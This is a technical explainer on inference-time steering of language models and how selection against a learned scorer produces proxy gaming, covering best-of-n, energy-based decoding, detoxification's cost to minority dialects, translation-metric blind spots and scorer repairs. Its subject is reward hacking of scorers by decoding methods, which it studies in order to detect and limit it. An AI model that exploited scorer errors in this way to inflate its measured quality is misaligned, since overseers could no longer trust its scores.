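Caution gives up less quality at large $n$ because returns diminish even with a perfect scorer. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), which also studies pessimistic selection, calculates the gains from a perfect scorer when quality follows a bell curve. On average, the best of 10 answers is 1.5 standard deviations better than a single draw, the best of 100 is 2.5 and the best of 1,000 is 3.2.

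### Sampling instead of maximising

With more compute, a search for the highest score optimizes harder against the scorer, while a program that samples from $\pi_\lambda$ approximates a fixed target more closely. In the invented film reviews, a perfect search would always return a sarcastic pan, because sarcastic pans score highest. Sampling does not remove gaming, since exact sampling returns a sarcastic pan 22% of the time at strength 2 and 95% of the time at strength 20.

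Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Piece in Pre-trained Model Evaluation*, use a sampling method called energy-based decoding. The program draws four answers, calculates the mean and standard deviation of their scores, and starts from the best one. It then repeatedly cuts the current answer at a random block boundary, keeps the part before the cut and has the base model write a new ending. If the new answer scores higher, the program accepts it. Otherwise it accepts it with probability

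$$e^{\lambda(a' - a)}$$

where $a'$ and $a$ are the new and old scores in standard deviations. At $\lambda = 2$, a new answer that is half a standard deviation worse replaces the old one 37% of the time.

These occasional steps down distinguish the method from a search. The base model's probabilities cancel out of the formula because the base model wrote the new ending, so likely endings already come up more often. This holds if the choice of cut does not depend on the answer. The published procedure places cuts at block boundaries of the current answer, so the cancellation may be only approximate when answers differ in length.

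The method raised the score of Qwen3-8B-Base on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of instruction following, from 8.8 to 44.5. Ordinary sampling is a weak baseline here, because this model was not trained to follow instructions and often continues the prompt instead of answering it.

The actual steering strength varies between prompts because the program divides the scores by a standard deviation estimated from only four answers. If those four happen to have similar scores, small differences have too much influence.

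### Weights on single tokens

In tokenwise steering, $\lambda$ sets how much a higher score can make up for a lower probability. Suppose one candidate word has probability 0.5 and score 0.4, and another has probability 0.001 and score 0.9. Under the base model, the first is 500 times as likely as the second. Steering multiplies the second candidate's odds against the first by $e^{\lambda/2}$, because its score is 0.5 higher, so the two become equally likely when $\lambda$ is about 12.4. Above that weight, the more likely of the two is a word that the base model would use there once in 1,000 times.

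Restricting the choice to likely tokens limits this, but using a fixed number of candidates is crude. After "the United States of", one continuation has nearly all the probability, so the 20 most probable tokens include 19 poor ones. A cut-off relative to the most probable token, like the one Berdoz and colleagues use, leaves fewer candidates when the base model gives one token most of the probability and more when it spreads the probability over many.

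Fluency drops at high weights because small distortions add up across tokens. An average divergence of 0.05 nats per token totals 10 nats over 200 tokens, about the same divergence as picking the best of 60,000 complete answers would produce. Each unlikely word also gives the base model a more unusual prefix to continue.

The designer has to retune the weight $\lambda$ after replacing the scorer, because the new scores may be on a different scale, and doubling every score has the same effect as doubling $\lambda$. Best-of-n depends only on the ranking, so doubling the scores doesn't change which candidate is selected. The weight and the number of candidates also need tuning together, as Rashid and colleagues' summarisation runs showed.

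### Equal divergence, unequal exposure

KL divergence seems to be a common scale for these settings. Choosing the best of 4 whole answers gives a divergence of at most 0.64 nats. Choosing among 4 candidates at each of 4 blocks gives at most 2.55 nats, because the divergences from the four choices add up. Both methods generate the same number of tokens if the answers are equally long.

Best-of-n needs about 34 whole answers to reach the same limit as the four blocks, but equal divergence doesn't make the two methods equally easy to game. KL divergence averages the logarithm of the factor by which steering raises each text's probability, so a few enormous increases barely affect it. The quantity $C$ averages the factor itself. Huang and colleagues use it to limit the damage from scorer errors:

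$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\,|\text{error}(y)|\,\big] \le \varepsilon\sqrt{C(\pi)}$$

For best-of-n with continuous scores, $C$ is $n^2/(2n-1)$, and for several blocks the factors multiply.

| Selection | KL limit (nats) | Largest increase in a text's probability | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 4 answers | 0.64 | 4 times | 2.3 |
| Best of 34 answers | 2.56 | 34 times | 17 |
| Best of 4 at each of 4 blocks | 2.55 | 256 times | 27 |

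At nearly the same divergence, the error limit is about a quarter higher for the blocks than for the 34 whole answers, even if both scorers have the same $\varepsilon$. The prefix scorer's $\varepsilon$ is usually larger because of its estimation error.

The gap can be far wider. For example, one system might produce only the better half of the base model's answers, each twice as often. Another might behave like the base model 90% of the time and otherwise write a type of answer that the base model produces once in 26,400 attempts. Both systems have a KL divergence of 0.69 nats from the base model. If the scorer wrongly gives that rare type the highest score, the first system produces it at most once in 13,200 answers and the second once in 10.

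## Testing whether the intended property is there

The proxy score rises whether steering succeeds or fails, so a test needs evidence independent of the scorer. Tuning needs the same evidence, since HedgeTune starts from true scores. The checks below start with automatic ones, which show which settings and outputs a person should review.

### Five checks in order

The team first runs the same prompts at steering strength zero, at the planned strength, and at several weaker and stronger settings, including one strong enough to do visible damage. To vary $n$ in best-of-n, the team can divide a large pool of answers into groups of different sizes. *Meta Flow Maps enable scalable reward alignment* (2026), a paper on image generation, does this and averages the winning scores from 128 separate groups for each $n$.

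The sweep shows how close the planned steering strength is to causing proxy gaming, but only if a measure other than the scorer can detect the gaming. The scorer's warnings become less useful as strength rises. In the robot experiments of *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models*, the verifier had predicted that a growing share of the selected unsafe actions would be safe as $n$ increased.

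Next, a held-out evaluator scores every output from the sweep. This takes little enough compute to run on thousands of texts, and it catches faults peculiar to the steering scorer but misses those the two models share. Suppose each model wrongly passes 10% of texts that lack the property. The evaluator still catches 90% of the bad texts that steering gets past the scorer if the models' mistakes are unrelated, but none if they make the same mistakes. A team should therefore choose an evaluator trained on different data from the scorer, and check it against human ratings of steered text before relying on it.

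People then blindly rate a sample of steered and unsteered texts, shown in random order without the scores, by answering a question about the property itself. This can reveal errors that all the automatic models share, but raters may not notice some errors, such as a plausible but false claim, and the sample can easily miss rare faults. If one output in 200 has some fault, a random sample of 200 will contain no example of it 37% of the time.

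To find such faults, someone reads the highest-scoring outputs at each steering strength and the outputs on which the scorer and the evaluator disagree most. This can reveal problems like Snell and colleagues' short, repetitive solutions. The highest-scoring outputs are not a representative sample, so they show what the faults look like but not how common they are. Once the reader spots a pattern, a program can often count how many of all the outputs contain it.

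The last check is to measure fluency, topic and groups of speakers separately, because an average can hide a loss in any of them. Human raters confirmed that Liu and colleagues' tree search improved sentiment, but they also found the text less relevant to the prompt. Perplexity is an easy measure of fluency to compute, but repetitive text can have a low perplexity, so fluency needs at least one other measure. Each group needs enough prompts of its own, because a rate measured on 50 prompts has a margin of error of up to 14 percentage points. This check also misses losses in any group that nobody measured separately.

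### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a classifier passes 20% of the base model's unsteered outputs and 95% of the steered ones. Blind raters check random samples of the passing outputs from each group and confirm the property in 90% of the unsteered sample and 65% of the steered sample (130 of 200, plus or minus 7 points).

| | Before steering | After steering |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs that pass the scorer | 20% | 95% |
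| Passing outputs that people confirm | 90% | 65% |
| All outputs that pass and that people confirm | 18% | 62% |
| All outputs that pass but lack the property | 2% | 33% |

Steering raised the pass rate by 75 points but the confirmed share by only 44, so 31 points of the apparent gain are false. This is proxy gaming, and it has made the scorer less trustworthy. Yet the share of confirmed outputs more than tripled, and it is about 55% even at the bottom of the margin of error, so steering has done no net harm by this measure.

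A team that looked only at the accuracy of a pass would switch off a system that helps, while one that looked only at the confirmed total might assume that more steering would help further. Suppose 99% of outputs pass at a stronger setting and people confirm 45% of those. The confirmed total is then also about 45%, so overoptimisation has begun somewhere between the two settings.

The value of reaching 62% also depends on how much harm a false pass does. Suppose users see only outputs that pass, each confirmed output adds one point, and each false pass subtracts $c$ points. The average value per output is $0.18 - 0.02c$ before steering and about $0.62 - 0.33c$ after it. These are equal when $c$ is about 1.4. If $c$ is higher, the unsteered system is better, even though most of its outputs fail and never reach users.

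The table leaves out the outputs that fail the scorer, and some of those may also have the property. If raters found it in half of them, 58% of all outputs would have the property before steering and 64% after, a difference within the margin of error. The team should therefore also have people rate a sample of the rejected outputs, particularly from the unsteered system, where 80% of outputs are rejected.

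### Detoxification: what low scores meant to people

Toxicity was an early target for classifier-guided decoding, and researchers mostly measured it with another classifier. Their main benchmark, RealToxicityPrompts, has 100,000 openings from web text. The language model generates 25 continuations of 20 tokens for each opening, and Perspective API, a classifier trained on online comments that people rated for toxicity, scores them. The score is meant to be the probability that a text is toxic.

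*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) compared automatic toxicity scores with human judgements. The base model had 1.4 billion parameters. One method, a filter, drew up to four continuations and returned the first with a toxicity score below 0.01, or the lowest-scoring one if none qualified. The researchers trained a separate classifier for the filter to keep Perspective API as a held-out evaluator. Another method, PPLM, uses a classifier to adjust the base model's internal activations as it generates text. The researchers also trained new models on text with toxic documents removed, which changes the weights.

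The table shows how often at least one of the 25 continuations scored above 0.5.

| Method | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 87% | 44% |
| PPLM | 76% | 25% |
| Filter | 31% | 5% |
| PPLM and filter | 23% | 3% |
| PPLM, filter and the most strictly filtered training data | 8% | 1% |

At least three human raters judged each of 300 continuations per method. Few steered texts had high automatic scores, so Welbl and colleagues included extra high-scoring ones and reweighted the results to compensate. The raters also found less toxicity after each kind of intervention, and methods with lower automatic scores generally had lower human ones. Steering had therefore produced a real improvement. The raters agreed only moderately (0.49 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance), which is typical for toxicity ratings.

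Perspective API's automatic toxicity scores were misleading at the high end. People found far fewer toxic texts among continuations scored above 0.75 than the scores implied, and most of the continuations in this range were harmless after the strongest interventions.

Part of this drop would occur without any gaming, even if the evaluator's error rates stayed the same. For example, if 100 of 1,000 texts are toxic and a classifier flags 90% of toxic texts and 2% of harmless ones, it flags 90 toxic and 18 harmless texts, so 83% of its flags are correct. If steering leaves only 5 toxic texts, the same classifier flags four or five of them and about 20 harmless ones, so fewer than one flag in five is correct. In the worked example, by contrast, the error rate rose. If all the rejected outputs lacked the property, the scorer passed 2% of bad outputs before steering and 87% afterwards.

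Once most flagged texts are harmless, a team that keeps lowering the score will mainly remove harmless text. When Welbl and colleagues manually read flagged texts from the model trained on the most strictly filtered data, 30.2% contained the word "gay", which indicates the kind of harmless text that would be removed. The researchers say it is unclear whether lower automatic scores would reduce toxicity any further.

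They also found that the benchmark is flawed because it stops after exactly 20 tokens, which can cut the last word short to "ass" and trigger the classifier. Automatic scores tended to be closer to human scores when continuations were longer and ended with a complete sentence.

### The cost to minority dialects

Welbl and colleagues' raters saw hardly any loss of quality. Averaged over all prompts, ratings for comprehensibility, grammar and consistency with the prompt changed by at most 4%. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) separated their results by dialect and found much larger losses.

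"Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices" tests GPT-2 medium steered in four ways: PPLM, fine-tuning on non-toxic text, a filter that returns the least toxic of 10 continuations, and GeDi, which combines the base model's token probabilities with those of a smaller language model trained on non-toxic text. The test texts are harmless tweets in White-Aligned English, equivalents in African-American English, and tweets that mention a minority identity with words such as "gay" or "Muslim". Perplexity is calculated on these human-written tweets, so higher perplexity after steering means the model has become worse at predicting such language.

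PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on the tweets in White-Aligned English and by 4.3 on those that mention minority identities. In the sweep of GeDi's strength, perplexity without steering was about three times as high on African-American English as on White-Aligned English, and at the strongest setting it was almost 400 times as high. The gap widened as the strength increased, but a few words with almost no probability can dominate perplexity, so a reader wouldn't necessarily find the output 400 times worse.

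Human ratings showed the same pattern. Crowdworkers compared steered continuations with unsteered ones for 50 prompts in African-American English and 50 in White-Aligned English. They found all four methods less toxic than plain GPT-2. More than 80% judged GeDi less on topic, and they preferred it on this measure half as often after the African-American English prompts as after the White-Aligned ones. All the methods except fine-tuning also lost fluency. The size of each difference is uncertain because there were so few prompts. Xu and colleagues attribute part of the loss to training the methods on online comments rather than tweets.

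They trace the unequal loss to the toxicity labels. Annotators who don't know African-American English often mistake it for toxic language, and many toxic comments attack minorities, so both the dialect and words for minority identities become associated with the toxic label. Pang and colleagues' ellipses were a harmless example of the same problem. A held-out evaluator trained on similar comments will probably have it too.

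Welbl and colleagues found evidence of this by prompting their models with tweets in both dialects and applying the benchmark's measure, the chance that at least one of 25 continuations scores above 0.5.

| Model | Perspective API: African-American English | Perspective API: White-Aligned English | People: African-American English | People: White-Aligned English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 72% | 59% | 0.11 | 0.10 |
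| Most strictly filtered training data | 22% | 14% | 0.02 | 0.04 |

The human columns give average toxicity ratings from 0 to 1, so only the differences between dialects can be compared with the automatic columns. People's ratings showed no clear difference between the dialects, but the standard errors were 0.02 to 0.04, so a small difference could have gone unnoticed.

Perplexity is a poor way to look for this harm in best-of-n and other filters. Xu and colleagues could not use it for their filter, because the filter acts only after the model has written the text. Welbl and colleagues prove a more general limit. If a filter accepts every text with a probability of at least $\varepsilon$, it can raise the average loss per token, which is the logarithm of perplexity, by at most

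$$\frac{-\ln \varepsilon}{n}$$

on a text of $n$ tokens. A filter that discarded nine in ten texts about female actors and no others would raise the loss on a 100-token text by at most 0.023 nats per token. Nobody would notice the change in perplexity, but texts about female actors would become far rarer. Counting how often the system writes about each group, or responds to it on topic, is a better test.

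Later automatic comparisons still show a trade-off between toxicity and fluency. *DESTEIN* (2024) first rescored the prompts, because Perspective API's scores had changed since the benchmark appeared. With GPT2-large as the base model, GeDi lowered the chance of a toxic continuation from 57% to 31%, and DExperts, which steers with a pair of smaller language models, lowered it to 9%. Perplexity rose from 27 to 68 with GeDi and 74 with DExperts. The share of distinct two-word sequences, a common measure of variety, stayed at about 0.85 in all three cases, so a team that tracked only toxicity and variety would have missed the loss of fluency. Because all these measures are automatic, they can't show how much of the reduction in toxicity people would notice.

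### Translation: wrong numbers and names

Translation makes it easier to see what minimum Bayes risk decoding does when its quality metric has a blind spot, because a rater can compare the output with its source and a program can count some errors. In *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Amrhein and Sennrich (2022) used the method to look for blind spots in COMET, a neural metric trained to predict human ratings of translations.

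Researchers drew 100 translations of each of about 2,000 sentences, half from German to English and half from English to German, and used the COMET metric to select one for each sentence. When they read the selected translations, they noticed wrong numbers and names. In one German sentence, a musician called Green left his band in 1970, but the selected translation gives the year as 1980.

A program compared the numbers in every source and translation, and the researchers removed false alarms such as "3 pm" becoming "15:00". In translations selected with BLEU and chrF++, two metrics that count overlapping words or characters, 4.4% and 4.6% of the numbers were wrong. The error rate was 7.2% with the 2020 version of COMET and 16.6% with a 2021 version trained on more detailed ratings. COMET also did worse on names. From English to German, personal names matched the reference translation 54%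 of the time with the 2020 version and 62% with chrF++. Names in a second human translation matched the reference 78% of the time, so part of the shortfall comes from legitimate differences in spelling and wording.

Amrhein and Sennrich next changed single words in correct translations and measured how much COMET's score fell. From German to English, a wrong number lowered the score by 0.064 on average, a wrong noun by 0.320, and an unrelated sentence by 1.277. The pattern held when COMET compared translations with human references instead of other samples.

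An earlier test had not revealed the problem. In the 2021 evaluation of metrics at WMT, the main annual conference on machine translation, COMET mostly ranked a correct translation above a copy with altered numbers. Even a tiny penalty for the altered numbers is enough to produce that ranking. Candidates in a real pool differ in many ways, so slightly better phrasing can outweigh a wrong year. A team that tests a scorer on pairs with a single difference should therefore compare the size of the penalties as well as the ranking.

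Adding about 61,000 examples with deliberate errors to the training data helped only partly. The match between numbers in the source and the translation rose from 90.3% to 92.7% for German to English and from 89.1% to 90.2% for English to German. Beam search, which looks for a high-probability translation without using a quality metric, matched about 96% in both directions.

Selection with a learned metric can still improve translations overall. Amrhein and Sennrich cite a study in which people preferred translations selected with BLEURT, another neural metric, to those from beam search. But as in the worked example, one kind of error can become more common even as the average improves. A wrong dose or date may matter more than smooth phrasing, so a team should count such errors separately.

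### When the evaluator resembles the scorer

Researchers often select translations with one metric and report another. In *Adding Chocolate to Mint*, Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) tested whether this is enough to make the evaluation reliable. They define metric interference as evaluating an output with a metric that influenced it, or with a related metric. In one experiment, they had a 7-billion-parameter translation model write 20 Chinese translations of each English text, then used different metrics to select the final translation.

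| Selection method | chrF | COMET | BLEURT | CometKiwi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 43.2 | 87.2 | 72.9 | 81.2 |
| COMET | 39.8 | 88.4 | 72.6 | 82.0 |
| BLEURT | 38.9 | 87.1 | 74.3 | 81.7 |

Each metric used for selection gave its highest score to the translations it selected. CometKiwi, a neural metric that needs no reference translation, scored both selected sets above greedy decoding, while chrF scored both well below it. The averages alone aren't enough to tell which is right. CometKiwi may share faults with the other two neural metrics, and chrF may penalise good translations that use different words from the reference.

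Pombal and colleagues compared changes in COMET and chrF scores on individual translations. Between greedy output from a large and a small model, the two metrics moved in the same direction for more than 70% of the texts. When they used COMET to select translations, that share fell to about 63%, and in about a third of cases COMET rose while chrF fell. Texts with no change in chrF still gained almost 2 COMET points on average, which would normally indicate a clear improvement. Selecting with BLEURT distorted COMET scores in a similar but weaker way, even though COMET was not used in the selection.

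Language models used as judges showed the same problem. When Prometheus 2 selected Chinese-to-English translations, the average rating it gave rose from 3.54 to 4.06, while COMET fell from 81.6 to 80.8 and chrF from 49.8 to 47.0.

Human ratings from the 2024 WMT competition give a more direct test. Tower-v2, a system that used COMET to select its translations, came first in all 11 language pairs according to the automatic metrics, but not according to the human raters. Pombal and colleagues measured how well each metric's comparisons between Tower-v2 and the other systems matched the human ones, where 1 is perfect agreement. COMET scored 0.828, and two other neural metrics, MetricX and XCOMET, did no better, at 0.822 and 0.820. chrF, the metric least similar to COMET, scored only 0.596. An evaluator has to be both accurate and independent of the steering metric, and no single metric here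 was clearly both.

Their method, MintAdjust, learns to predict COMET's score from several other metrics, using translations that no metric has selected. It then replaces COMET's inflated scores with these predictions. Across all comparisons, it matched COMET's 0.828. When only strong systems were compared, it scored 0.685, compared with 0.678 for COMET, about 0.65 for the other neural metrics and 0.456 for chrF. The improvement over COMET is small, and 0.685 is too low to replace human ratings when a team is choosing between two good systems.

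Some later studies take these precautions. *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation* (2025) uses CometKiwi only to select translations, then evaluates them with five other metrics and some human ratings. Two of the five, BLEU and chrF++, measure overlap with a reference, so the evaluation doesn't depend entirely on neural metrics. However, another of the five, XCOMET, is closely related to CometKiwi, and the human ratings cover only English to Japanese, one of the seven language pairs.

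Even a metric whose scores closely match human ratings may capture only part of what people value. *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?* (2025) finds that WMT's usual way of grading metrics favours those sensitive to adequacy (whether a translation preserves the source's meaning) over those sensitive to fluency. A version of CometKiwi was much more sensitive to adequacy than to fluency, while MetricX was more balanced. The separate check on fluency is therefore still needed when an evaluator has a high grade.

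The organisers of the 2025 competition warned about interference when they published its automatic results in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025). They combined three trained metrics with two language-model judges, partly to reduce the advantage of systems optimised for a metric. They acknowledged that trained metrics tend to agree with one another, and that some teams had used the same judging method as a reward model.

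The English-to-Egyptian-Arabic ranking shows that the choice of evaluator can change which system scores higher. Shy-hunyuan-MT, a 7-billion-parameter system, came first, and Gemini 2.5 Pro came eighth. The trained metrics favoured Shy-hunyuan-MT, with XCOMET giving it 0.388 and Gemini 0.267. GPT-4.1, acting as a judge, favoured Gemini, with 84.5 to Shy-hunyuan-MT's 75.0. *Shy-hunyuan-MT at WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (2025) reports that the developers trained the system by reinforcement learning on a combined reward, partly to align it with evaluation metrics. That training changed the model's weights, so this is not a case of decoding alone.

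The official ranking used human ratings. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that professional annotators marked errors in the translations for half of the 30 language pairs. Gemini 2.5 won most often, according to *WMT 2025 Machine Translation Benchmark* (Dranch, 2025), a summary by one of the organisers. This fits the warning that automatic metrics had inflated some systems' scores, but a count of wins across languages doesn't show how much any one system's score was inflated.

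### A test design from image generation

*When Inference-Time Reward Steering Hacks the Reward*, a study of image generation, offers a good template for a held-out test. An image generator starts from one category, such as pandas, while a reward model steers it towards a text prompt for another, such as a lion. The researchers chose 50 such pairs so that some were close in meaning and others far apart.

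Steering worked when the generator's category was close to the one the prompt requested. When the generator was steered from panda to lion, a held-out classifier assigned a probability of 0.81 to lion. When the two categories were more than a certain distance apart, the reward stayed high at 0.34, about the same as when they matched, but two held-out classifiers assigned the requested category a probability of only about 0.14. A second reward model, not used for steering, scored these images at −0.71, compared with +0.30 for images generated when the categories matched. A separate image model also placed them far from typical images of either category. The researchers found the same pattern when they steered with a different reward model.

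The close pairs make the result more convincing because they show that a held-out classifier can assign a high probability to a steered image, so the low probabilities on distant pairs are not simply an effect of steering. The matching images provide a normal reward for judging whether 0.34 is high. Repeating the test with another reward model makes it less likely that the failure was specific to the first one. However, the researchers note that all four of their checks rely on models with closely related pretraining, so they treat the results as further proxies and not as the truth.

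A team could apply the same design to text by varying how far the request is from what the base model would normally write. For positive sentiment, it could use neutral, mildly negative and strongly negative openings, and compare the steered texts with positive texts that the base model wrote without steering. If the proxy score stays high on the strongly negative openings while the held-out evaluator's score falls sharply, those outputs are the ones to send to the human raters first.

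## Repairing a scorer that is being gamed

Testing reveals texts that score well but lack the intended property, and the best repair depends on what those texts have in common. If they share a trick, such as misspelling harmful words, the team can train the scorer on more texts like them. If a separately trained scorer rates them low, the team can combine the two scorers. If they overdo something that is good in moderation, the team can add a second score that penalises the excess. If the scorer ranks texts well but the gaps between its scores are too large or too small for decoding, rescaling the scores may be enough.

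### Texts that fool the scorer

The team can pair each text that fooled the scorer with a good answer to the same prompt, then retrain the scorer to prefer the good answer. But testing may turn up only a few dozen such texts. In *Reward Models Can Improve Themselves*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2025) describe REFORM, a method that finds more by steering the language model toward texts that fool the scorer.

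To find bad text that the scorer overrates, REFORM needs a model that reliably writes bad text. The researchers train one on preference data with the winners and losers swapped. At each position this model, $\pi_-$, proposes its five most probable tokens, and the program picks the token $v$ with the highest value of

$$r(y_{\le t}, v) + \alpha \log \pi_-(v \mid y_{\le t})$$

To find bad text that the scorer overrates, the program applies the ARGS rule to a deliberately bad base model and searches for high rewards. The weight $\alpha$ keeps the text fluent. To find good text that the scorer underrates, the program uses a model trained on the original preferences and searches for low rewards.

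The search covers only the 5% of training pairs that the scorer ranks correctly with the most confidence, because earlier work suggested that these pairs influence the scorer most. The program keeps a new text only if it reverses a ranking, for example when a bad text outscores the good answer in its pair. The researchers add the resulting pairs to the original data and train a new scorer from scratch.

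They tested it on answers that another language model had altered by adding padding, capitalising or misspelling harmful words, or repeating harmful phrases. Pathmanathan and Huang's *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, a fuller 2026 version of the paper, reports that retraining improved robustness by 35 to 45% on average, with a slight loss on capitalisation. The table shows how often scorers built on Mistral 7B ranked unaltered test pairs correctly.

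| Scorer | HH-RLHF dialogues | BeaverTails safety data |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.3% | 68.8% |
| Retrained from scratch with the new pairs | 62.7% | 67.0% |
| Original, fine-tuned on the new pairs alone | Not reported | 51.5% |

Each test used 512 pairs, so the retrained scorer ranked about three fewer pairs correctly on one dataset and nine fewer on the other, which could be chance. Fine-tuning on the new pairs alone left the scorer barely better than random guessing. A variant that penalised changes to the scorer's internal representations reached only 52.3%. The repair therefore requires a full training run, plus the search and the models that write the texts.

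REFORM's advantage is smallest in finding bad text that scores too high, which is the only kind of error a search can exploit. Random edits and prompts based on a list of attributes found such text about as well. Considering ten or more tokens instead of five uncovered more overrated texts, but they were less readable. REFORM was clearly better at finding good text that scores too low. Correcting those errors helps a search find good answers, but it doesn't remove anything the search could exploit.

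REFORM's labels are another weakness, because the method assumes that a model trained on good answers writes good answers. For a prompt asking what to put in someone's shampoo as a prank, the dataset's preferred answer suggests glitter and the rejected one suggests dirt or cat litter. REFORM generated a rambling, misspelled refusal and counted it as a good answer that the scorer had underrated. The scorer gave the refusal −3.56 and the cat litter answer 0.73, and many people would agree with that ranking. Pathmanathan and Huang note that a team could have people label the new texts before retraining, and examples like this one make that a sensible expense.

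They also used the repaired scorer to pick the best of 16 answers. Gemini, as the judge, rated the selected answers about as harmless as before or slightly more so. This shows that the repair did no obvious damage, but picking from 16 samples optimizes only weakly against a scorer, and an ordinary base model rarely writes the odd capitals and misspellings that the repair targeted. A harder test would be to run the same search against the new scorer and count how many rankings the search can still reverse.

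### Scorers that make different mistakes

An ensemble combines the scores of several scorers. In the invented example below, five scorers rate three answers to the same prompt.

| Answer | Five scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.68, 0.69, 0.70, 0.71, 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Bad, fools one scorer | 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 3.0 | 0.76 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
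| Bad, fools all five | 0.85, 0.88, 0.90, 0.92, 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.90 |

The mean ranks the second answer above the good one, because one very high score can outweigh four low ones. The lowest score and the variance penalty reject the second answer. None of the three rules rejects the last answer, because its scores are all similar.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested these rules using best-of-$n$ with up to 12,500 answers per prompt. They trained five 44-million-parameter scorers on the same data with different random seeds, and used a 7-billion-parameter reward model to supply the "true" scores. At the largest $n$, the ensembles did about 30% better than a single scorer on average, and up to about 75% better when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. With the wrong labels, averaging the scores still led to overoptimisation,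 but taking the lowest score or penalising variance did not. Adding a fourth scorer helped noticeably, but adding a fifth made little difference.

These figures probably overstate the benefit for a team that tunes $n$. A single scorer that has passed its peak looks worst at 12,500 answers, but such a team would have stopped earlier. The wrong labels were also flipped at random, which does less harm than consistent errors.

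Averaging removes only the part of the error that differs between scorers. If each of $k$ scorers has error variance $\sigma^2$ and any two errors have correlation $\rho$, the error of the mean has variance

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{k}\right)$$

If the scorers' errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging five scorers reduces the error variance by 40%, and no number of scorers can reduce it by more than half. Steering makes this problem worse because it favors texts with high combined scores, and errors that all the scorers share raise that score most reliably.

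Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, investigated where shared errors come from. At each of three sizes, they pre-trained five T5 language models that differed only in their random seed, then fine-tuned each one five times as a scorer. The 25 scorers of a given size were about equally accurate on ordinary test data. But when one scorer picked the best of $n$ answers, scorers built on the same pre-trained model also overrated the winner, while scorers built on a different one scored it significantly lower. Even at the largest size tested, 3 billion parameters, two scorers with different pre-training picked different winners from 16 answers more than half the time.

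Ensembles of scorers with different pre-training beat those whose scorers differed only in fine-tuning, and both beat single scorers. But some faults survived in every ensemble, because new random seeds can't remove patterns that every scorer learns from the preference data. After reinforcement learning, summaries became too short when the reward was for factual accuracy and too wordy when it was for general quality, and chatbot replies became formulaic.

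Eisenstein and colleagues found that taking the lowest score worked worse than the other ways of combining scores, although it had worked well for Coste and colleagues. They also point out that preference training determines only the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt, so one scorer may rate every answer to that prompt 3 points lower than the others do. Under the lowest-score rule, that scorer alone would then determine which answer wins. They fix this with a small training penalty that keeps the two scores in each pair summing to about zero.

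Five scorers take five times the scoring computation of one. This is practical when small scorers judge finished answers, but a tokenwise method that scores ten candidates in separate calls would need 50 calls per token. Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, save memory and training time by giving one shared network several small output layers, and report performance similar to a full ensemble. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which ensembles of small add-on modules, trained inside the network, resisted gaming better than separate output layers. In each design, the scorers share a pre-trained model, so the shared errors that Eisenstein and colleagues measured are likely to remain.

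Scorers from different developers vary more. In the reward-shaping study that found no benefit from Controlled Decoding on Llama, Wang and colleagues had three public reward models rank ten replies to each of 300 prompts. UltraRM and a Skywork model built on Qwen disagreed on 40% of pairs and chose the same best reply for only 20% of prompts. Random rankings would disagree on 50% of pairs and share a best reply for 10% of prompts. Some of this disagreement reflects taste, because the models were trained on different people's preferences, so an ensemble that penalises all disagreement will also reject good answers that only some people like.

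### A trait that goes too far

Some texts game a scorer by having too much of the trait it rewards. A headline should make people want to read the article, but a system that rewards only this will produce clickbait. Averaging an ensemble of scorers doesn't help here, because every scorer trained to reward engagement would score clickbait highly.

Aperstein, Halifa and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-guided headline rewriting for clickability enhancement without clickbait*, use two scorers that pull in opposite directions. At each position, the program adjusts the base model's score for a candidate token $v$ to

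$$\log \pi_0(v \mid y_{\le t}) + \lambda_{+}\, S_{\text{engage}}(y_{\le t}, v) - \lambda_{-}\, S_{\text{clickbait}}(y_{\le t}, v)$$

The engagement score measures the use of chosen devices, such as a question or a curiosity gap, and the clickbait score estimates the probability that the headline is clickbait. Both scorers are small classifiers trained on prefixes. They add little computation, but the team has two weights to tune.

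The training data came from neutral Reuters headlines. For each one, GPT-4o-mini wrote a clickbait version using up to three of the devices. On held-out headlines made the same way, the clickbait scorer's AUROC was above 0.99, so it almost always ranked a clickbait headline above a neutral one. The researchers note that this is unsurprising for such artificial data. The result is weak evidence of how well the scorer works on headlines that people write.

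Nobody independent judged the rewritten headlines, and the researchers leave human ratings and real click data to future work. Their evidence is five examples, which they describe as more restrained with the penalty than without it. Some of the examples don't support that description. For a story about a $450 million Pentagon contract, the version with the penalty drops the amount and ends "But at What Cost to Taxpayers?", a suggestion that isn't in the original headline. Neither scorer compares the new headline with the old one, so the formula doesn't protect accuracy.

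The training data also does little to make the two scorers differ. Both were trained on plain Reuters headlines on one side and clickbait on the other, with no examples of headlines that were both engaging and fair. If both scorers measure only how far a headline is from Reuters style, their scores rise together, and the published weights of 0.5 for engagement and 1 for the penalty would together push the headline back towards that style. The published headlines are still dramatic, so the scorers may differ more than this, or the base model may produce the drama by itself. Generating rewrites with both weights at zero would help distinguish these explanations.

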